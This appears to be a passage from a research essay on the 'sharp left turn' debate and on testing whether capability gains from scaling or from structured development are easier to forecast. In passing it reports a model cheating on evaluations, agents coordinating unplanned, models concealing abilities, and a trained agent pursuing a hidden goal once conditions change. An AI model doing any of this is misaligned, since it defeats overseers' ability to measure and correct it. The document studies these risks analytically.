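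A commenter on Byrnes's essay expected progress to be gradual because extra compute improves models so little, citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the compute needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of the accuracy required. On that estimate, halving a model's error takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). This is a good reason to doubt that scaling alone will cause a sudden jump, but it doesn't address Byrnes's worry, which is about a change in how systems learn.

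Byrnes bets that the change will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and that people will waste that time. He doesn't insist that it will be very sharp. In early 2025 he wrote that public models did not yet combine generating, selecting and accumulating ideas to any significant degree, because anything they worked out in use was lost when their context ended.

Harnesses have since weakened this limit but not removed it. Lin and colleagues' automatic search for a better harness is a small example of all three steps, but it relied on tasks that a program could score. Models did much worse on the open-ended work in METR's November 2026 update, where judgement mattered more.

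### Whether good motives would survive

Autonomous learning would threaten alignment by giving a system ideas and options that nobody had considered during its training. Byrnes illustrates this with Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar and a drive to explore, and tests them in Africa, where both drives work well. When she returns in 2025, people are drinking Coca-Cola and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. The drives still operate much as she designed them, but people have used their knowledge to create a world in which she never tested them.

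Pope and Beren Millidge have argued that alignment should generalise further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Byrnes, for instance, does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI system could likewise learn to reject a dangerous project long before it could carry it out.

This is a strong reply to the idea that developers would have to teach a system separately how to behave in every new situation. But it depends on the system's motives staying fixed while its understanding of the world changes, and Byrnes is unsure that they would. He thinks careful developers could do better than Ev, since they have interpretability tools and can supervise their systems while they run, but he leans towards pessimism. A capability forecast can't settle this disagreement, because Pope and Byrnes could agree on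 exactly what a future system will be able to do and still disagree about its motives.

### Structure that slows a transition, and structure that causes one

Today people often decide which of a model's suggestions make sense and which to build on. Process-based development makes these decisions part of the design. If a person has to approve each step, the system can't move far beyond what people can judge, and people have a chance to clarify what they want when the system finds something new.

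Developers will probably have to give up more over time to keep this protection. Byrnes is willing to assume that AI tools could make alignment researchers about 50% more productive with people still closely involved, but he thinks a tenfold increase would require the more autonomous systems that he considers dangerous. Developers who insisted on approving every step would then give up most of the benefit, so human approval could be hardest to maintain when it mattered most.

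Modular development is better at exposing a transition than at preventing one. If a system stores what it learns in a separate memory, people can read the memory, delete entries or test the system without it. They can also measure how quickly the system improves as the memory grows while its base model stays fixed. Steady improvement across many tasks the system had never practised would be a sign of the kind of learning Byrnes describes.

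But a developer could build such a learner from ordinary modules by connecting a model that produces ideas to a checker that selects them and a memory that stores them. Each module might pass its own tests, and the new behaviour would appear only after the modules had run together for a long time. The memory would help overseers only while they could understand its contents. Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, which shows that overseers can't assume they will always be able to.

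Interactive development is the most likely route to a transition because it lets a system try things that no person suggested and keep what works. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* illustrates the benefit by comparing two ways to spend a week studying AI. A student could read papers in random order, spending exactly one second on each word, or could follow promising threads, stop to think and reread difficult passages. The commenter thinks the student would obviously learn far more the second way.

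A review of Soares's essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, suggests how reinforcement learning might also change a system's goals. Early in training, a network may contain a loose collection of methods that together achieve roughly what its developers want. Training strengthens the methods that are better at planning and pursuing long-term goals, because they earn more reward, and eventually the whole network may behave like a single capable agent. Training favours this agent because it performs well, whether or not it has the goals that the earlier collection seemed to pursue.

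This is a hypothesis, since the reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well. The hypothesis also leaves out cases in which the reward depends on the goal itself. If the new agent's goals led it to behave badly during training, it would earn less reward, and training would tend to change those goals. The danger is an agent that behaves well in every situation the developers test but pursues a different goal when the situation changes.

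The kind of structure most likely to produce a sharp left turn is therefore harder to forecast from its parts than some other kinds.

### Warning signs beneath an abrupt change

In the 2022 post "We may be able to see sharp left turns coming", Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda proposed a way to get earlier warning of a sharp left turn. They discussed seven tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, on which performance rose sharply at a certain model size. On the same tasks, the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it) had risen smoothly. Perez and Nanda wanted to use this finding, which is part of the wider dispute about emergence, for safety.

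They proposed measuring the log-likelihood of behaviours such as deception and power-seeking in models that do not yet show them. If the probability of a deceptive answer rose from one in a million in a small model to one in 10,000 in a larger one, its log-likelihood would rise from −13.8 to −9.2, even though testers would almost never see the answer from either model.

After criticism, Perez and Nanda clarified that they hoped to predict whether a dangerous behaviour would emerge and not exactly when. An upward trend would be a reason to worry, and might persuade other researchers to take the risk seriously before anything went wrong.

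One critic replied that even this went too far, because the post showed smooth curves only for tasks that had jumped. If tasks that never jump have equally smooth curves, a smooth curve doesn't help predict which tasks will jump. Suppose a forecaster gives a task a 20% chance of jumping, and that all tasks that jump have smooth curves, but so do 90% of those that don't. Seeing a smooth curve should raise the estimate only to about 22%.

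A rising log-likelihood may also reflect nothing more than general improvement. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, as another commenter pointed out, larger models gave higher probabilities to right and wrong answers alike until the two separated at a little over 10^22 operations of training. The commenter suggested that a better warning sign might be the difference

log P(harmful and coherent behaviour) − log P(coherent behaviour)

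Suppose a small model gives coherent answers 1% of the time and harmful coherent answers 0.01% of the time, while a larger model gives coherent answers 50% of the time and harmful coherent ones 0.1% of the time. Harmful answers are ten times as frequent in the larger model, which raises their log-likelihood by 2.3, but their share of coherent answers has fallen from 1% to 0.2%. Whether this is good news depends on whether the developer is more worried about how often the model gives harmful answers or about how likely a coherent answer is to be harmful.

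A third objection compared AI with chimpanzees. The measured log-likelihood of a chimpanzee inventing algebra would be close to minus infinity, even though humans, a closely related species, invented it. If a sharp left turn resembles the jump in ability between chimpanzees and humans, weaker systems may show no useful sign of the relevant behaviour.

Other commenters were more hopeful. One argued that forecasters could study the details that make a score jump, such as the length of the answer and the number of steps that have to be right. This commenter expected that someone who hadn't seen the large models' results could predict them from the smaller models' results, but agreed that only an experiment would show whether that was true. Nanda, who took a middle position, expected abrupt changes inside models to matter a great deal, based on his work on grokking, but wasn't sure whether deception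 would depend on one circuit or many. If deception depends on many circuits that form at different times, it may develop more smoothly than any one of them.

Patel and colleagues have since used proxy metrics to show that the general approach can work for ordinary abilities, but these metrics require expert solutions for comparison. One critic of the 2022 post asked what the equivalent would be for a model that conceals its abilities or hacks a graphics processor's firmware, and the answer is unclear. Researchers could write examples of such behaviour, but a model might give them a low probability only because of their phrasing.

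This method also works better for scaling than for autonomous learning. A model's log-likelihood for a given text stays the same as long as its weights and context do. If a system becomes more capable by adding to its memory, researchers who test the base model alone will see no change. They would have to test the model with its memory attached, and repeat the tests as the memory grew.

### What would change Soares's mind

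Soares recognised that his view could look unfalsifiable, and named some evidence that might change his mind. One example was a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model. Another was AI systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that developed without such a turn would convince him, but too late to be useful.

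The interpretability research in the earlier experiments does not amount to a technical understanding of intelligence. Even Gao and colleagues, who predicted some of a model's mistakes from its circuits, closely studied only a few simple circuits, all in small models.

It is harder to say whether models have passed the thresholds at which a sharp left turn would occur. They have reached several milestones that experts thought unlikely, while the highest score on Epoch's index has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024. This is some evidence against a version of the theory in which the turn comes as soon as models match experts on difficult problems. But Soares could reasonably reply that none of these systems was general enough. Nobody can show that he is wrong, because he named no threshold in advance.

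The safety problems in recent systems don't settle the question either. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, and OpenAI's agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned, so alignment was imperfect in systems whose capabilities had grown along fairly regular trends. But Soares predicted that alignment would fail during a much larger change. Byrnes's account suggests looking for a more specific threshold, where a system keeps extending its own knowledge in fields where no outside checker can tell it whether it is right.

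## How to test the claim

The most direct test would be to run both kinds of project from the same starting point and compare the results with forecasts made beforehand. No published study appears to have done this. In their review of earlier work, Kim and colleagues contrast a power-law curve for enlarging a model with an S-shaped curve for adding agents to a team. But the contrast doesn't show which curve is easier to forecast, and another paper they cite found no general pattern for teams.

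### The same starting point and the same budget

A laboratory whose present system is one model in one harness could run two kinds of project. In the scaling project, it trains a larger model with the same recipe and runs it in the old harness. In the structured project, it starts from the old model and adds modules, supervised steps or training through interaction. Each of these three practices needs its own series of projects. The laboratory should also retest the unchanged system at the end, because scores can move by several points by chance alone.

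A fourth system that has both the larger model and the new structure is worth the cost. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on a logic task called Web of Lies, where random guessing would score 50% on average. The table gives approximate scores with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that led the models to write out their reasoning.

| Prompt | Smallest model | Largest model |
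|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 50% |
| Written-out reasoning | 45% | 100% |

Scaling alone gained nothing and structure alone lost 5 points, but together they gained 50. A laboratory that tried each only separately would have concluded that neither was worth doing. There is also no sensible way to divide the 50 points between them.

Matching the budgets is difficult because the two projects cost money at different times. Suppose a larger model costs $10 million to train, while a team of agents costs $2 million to develop but $0.80 more per task to run. The team is cheaper overall until the laboratory has run 10 million tasks. The laboratory should decide in advance how many tasks to assume, and match total spending, including staff time and abandoned designs.

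Forecasters on both sides also need similar amounts of information. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results using only much smaller models, but developers can sometimes assemble a team of agents in an afternoon. If they have already run the team on 20 tasks, they are estimating its score from a sample rather than forecasting it. One reasonable rule would allow each side to spend 1% of its project's budget on preliminary trials and forbid running the complete system until both sides have submitted their forecasts. Those forecasting gains from structure could still test the parts separately or try the whole design with smaller models.

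### Forecasts made without the answers

In the 2022 discussion of Perez and Nanda's post, a participant, apparently Paul Christiano, proposed predicting large models' scores from small models' results, without seeing the large models' scores first. The forecaster would know how the task was scored, how much probability the small models gave to the right answers, how noisy their outputs were, and how all this varied between questions. The participant was willing to work out a precise bet that the forecasts would succeed.

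In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, raised the similar question of whether a forecaster could predict a large model's loss from small models and then convert that loss into a task score. Wei said researchers had not yet studied the relationship between loss and score well enough to know.

Organisers could run the same kind of test for structured development. They would give forecasters the design of a new harness, test results for its parts and the old system's scores, but hide the new system's scores. They should include projects that produced no gain, because forecasters who know that every harness raised scores already know much of the answer.

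Old results allow an easy first test, but forecasters may remember them, and any language model they use may have been trained on them. Projects still under way are better. Forecasters would send their predictions for the structured project and the scaling project to an outside organisation before the final systems existed. The forecasters should not be the developers, because a developer who has forecast a score of 70 may stop improving the system once it reaches 70.

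The final tasks should also be new to both the developers and the forecasting method. Patel and colleagues measured how much this matters by using proxy metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. They compared each ranking with the true one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. When they chose the best combination of three proxies using all the scores, it reached 0.88. When they chose it using only four of the benchmarks and 60% of the models, it averaged 0.78 on the other two benchmarks. The best single proxy fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Both methods still did much better than loss on ordinary web text, which reached 0.36, but choosing them in hindsight overstated how well they would work in practice.

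The test would need many scaling projects and many structured ones, because a single wrong assumption can spoil every forecast for a project, even one with hundreds of tasks. Suppose the average forecast error differs from project to project with a standard deviation of four points. Researchers would then need about 16 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between scaling and structure, and about 63 of each to detect a two-point difference. Few laboratories could afford 16 large training runs, so most of the scaling projects would have to use small models, and the results might not hold for large ones.

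### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two projects start from the same system, and forecasters predict its percentage score on five new tasks after each project.

| Task | Score before | Scaling: forecast | Scaling: result | Structure: forecast | Structure: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 40 | 43 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 62 | 64 | 60 | 42 |
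| D | 55 | 70 | 58 | 72 | 75 |
| E | 75 | 81 | 83 | 80 | 79 |

The forecasts missed by an average of 4.8 points for scaling and 7.8 for structure, so scaling looks more predictable. But structure also changed the scores more. Someone who predicted no change at all would have missed by 6.6 points for scaling and 13.4 for structure. A measure called skill takes this into account:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecasts) / (average error of a simple rule)

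With "no change" as the simple rule, skill is 0.27 for scaling and 0.42 for structure, so structure now looks more predictable.

A laboratory can use average error to estimate how far a score is likely to be from its forecast. It needs this estimate if it has promised a customer a certain score, or plans to add safeguards when a system reaches one. Skill measures how much better the forecasters did than someone who knew nothing about the project, so it is stronger evidence of how well they understood what the project would change.

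However, skill depends heavily on the simple rule used for comparison. Suppose earlier projects of both kinds had raised scores by an average of eight points. A rule that added eight points to every score would have missed by 1.8 points for scaling and 11.4 for structure. Measured against this rule, skill is −1.67 for scaling and 0.32 for structure.

The forecasters of scaling therefore did much worse than a rule of thumb. Scaling was still predictable, because its gains were so regular that a very simple method could predict them well. A test of predictability should compare the errors of the best method for each kind of project, with the methods chosen before the results are known. If the laboratory had chosen the rule for scaling and the forecasters for structure, the errors would have been 1.8 points for scaling and 7.8 points for structure.

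Five tasks are also too few to trust any of these comparisons. Without task D, skill relative to "no change" would be 0.60 for scaling and 0.23 for structure, which would reverse the original order.

The forecasts would have been a good guide to which project to choose for each task. The better project had the higher forecast on tasks A, C, D and E, and the projects tied on B. But the forecast differences on those four tasks were one to five points, while the actual differences were four to 22 points.

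Forecasters should give ranges as well as single numbers. If their 80% ranges had extended six points either side of each forecast for scaling and ten for structure, the ranges would have contained four of the five results for scaling and three of the five for structure. Three out of five is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because even perfectly calibrated 80% ranges would contain three or fewer of five independent results about 26% of the time.

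Coverage alone is also easy to game. Someone could achieve exactly 80% by giving a range of 0 to 100 for four tasks and an absurd range for the fifth. The interval score discourages this by penalising both wide ranges and misses. For an 80% range it is

interval score = width of the range + 10 × distance of the result outside it

If a result falls inside the range, the score is just the width of the range. Lower scores are better, and the average is 24 for scaling and 46 for structure. Zhang and colleagues use pinball loss, which similarly scores a single boundary.

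### Ways the comparison could mislead

R² depends on how widely the results vary, so comparing different kinds of forecast by R² can be misleading, even though it has no units. In the invented example, R² for the final scores is 0.80 for scaling and 0.44 for structure. When the same forecasts are scored on gains instead, R² is −6.4 for scaling and 0.37 for structure.

The scaling forecasts do well on final scores mainly because some tasks are much easier than others. Even a forecast of no change would have an R² of 0.74. The scaling forecasts do badly on gains because every gain was between three and nine points, so simply predicting the average gain was close for all of them and hard to beat. We therefore can't learn much by comparing Kim and colleagues' R² for agent systems with the R² of a loss curve.

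Reporting only successful designs would also bias the test. Suppose a laboratory tests ten harnesses on 100 tasks each, and none of them changes the true success rate of 50%. Through luck alone, the best of the ten will on average appear to gain nearly eight percentage points. If the laboratory publishes only that result, a correct forecast of no improvement will look wrong. Laboratories should therefore register every design and training run in advance, and count the designs they abandon and the runs that fail or need restarting.

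A harness can also be tuned to one model. Engineers have usually spent months adjusting the old harness to the old model, so putting a larger model into it may understate the gain from scaling. They could set a limit in advance on the hours spent adjusting the harness and use the same number in each project. For a structured project, they could then swap in a different model of similar ability and make a second forecast. This would show whether they could predict the value of the design itself or only its value for the original model.

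Forecasting is too easy when a system is already close to the maximum score. A system that scores 97% can gain at most three points, so a forecast of no change will look excellent unless the score falls. The starting system should score between about 20% and 80% on most tasks. Organisers should also include a separate group of tasks that it cannot do at all, to test whether forecasters can predict new abilities.

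Leaked test questions could favour either side. A larger model trained on more text is more likely to have memorised a published answer, while an agent with a web browser may look it up. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaks had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, but other tests may be less secure. Organisers could show forecasters some sample tasks and keep the rest offline until the final run.

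### Removing a part

Interpretability needs a separate test. Someone who claims to know what a part of a system does should predict the effect of removing or replacing it, and the developers should then make the change. For example, OpenAI could have predicted how much switching the two harness settings back would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's score in each puzzle game.

Predictions should cover the score on each type of task as well as the overall score. Suppose an agent scores 60% on long tasks and 80% on short ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. An engineer thinks the agent's memory matters only for long tasks, and predicts that without it the agent will score 30% on long tasks and still score 80% on short ones. The overall score would fall from 70% to 55%. If the agent actually scores 45% on long tasks and 65% on short ones, the engineer's prediction of the overall score is correct,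 but the engineer was wrong to think that memory matters only for long tasks.

A second forecaster should predict the same outcomes knowing only the names of the parts and the system's scores. If this forecaster is as accurate as the first, reading the traces or studying the circuits has not helped.

Removing parts one at a time can hide their importance when their functions overlap. If two checkers each catch 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. Removing either one lowers this by only 16 points, so each may look unimportant, but with both removed, no errors are caught. The test should therefore also remove some parts in pairs.

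Removing a part from a finished system also differs from building the system without it, because parts trained together may depend on each other in ways that separately trained parts would not. Forecasters should predict the results of both where the budget allows. A part's value may also not carry over to another system, as Khatri and colleagues found with their more precise arithmetic.

A large network trained end to end has no list of parts to remove, so researchers would first have to identify some, as Gao and colleagues did with circuits in small, sparse models. They could then compare the predicted effect of removing those parts with the effect of removing randomly chosen connections. If they found no parts whose removal had predictable effects, that would be evidence that the network was harder to interpret than a modular system, although better tools might later change the result.

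### Results that would decide it

Before the test, researchers should agree on how large a difference in average error will count, such as two points. The table lists some possible results from a long series of projects and the conclusion each would support.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Structured projects have smaller errors, better interval scores and higher skill against the best simple rule | Gains from structure are more predictable |
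| Scaling projects do better on all three measures | Gains from scaling are more predictable |
| Scaling projects have smaller errors, but structured projects have higher skill | Scaling is safer to plan around, while forecasters of structure know more about what their projects will change |
| People predict the effects of removing parts well but forecast new systems badly | Gains from structure are easier to explain than to forecast |
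| Only one kind of structure, such as modular development, beats scaling | The claim holds for that kind and not for structure in general |
| Systems with both changes score very differently from the sum of the separate gains | The two kinds of gain cannot be forecast separately |

The first two conclusions would be more convincing if they also held with another laboratory's models and on tasks the starting systems could not do at all.

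### Abilities that nobody has tested for

Even a long record of accurate forecasts would provide little evidence about rare jumps in capability. Suppose researchers complete 60 projects and none produces a jump that forecasters missed. The rate of such jumps could still be as high as about 5% per project, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the next 20 projects would have a 64% chance of including at least one.

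This calculation also assumes that future projects resemble the ones in the test. A system that began to build on its own discoveries, as Byrnes describes, might not resemble any of them, and its developers would have no record of forecasts for similar systems.

Forecasters can only be scored on tasks that somebody has thought to write. One participant in the 2022 discussion guessed that people surprised by a capability will usually find they had not known what to measure. Another suggested writing hundreds of tests for each worrying behaviour, such as seeking power. That would make it harder to miss a behaviour because of one question's wording, but people would still have to think of the behaviour first.
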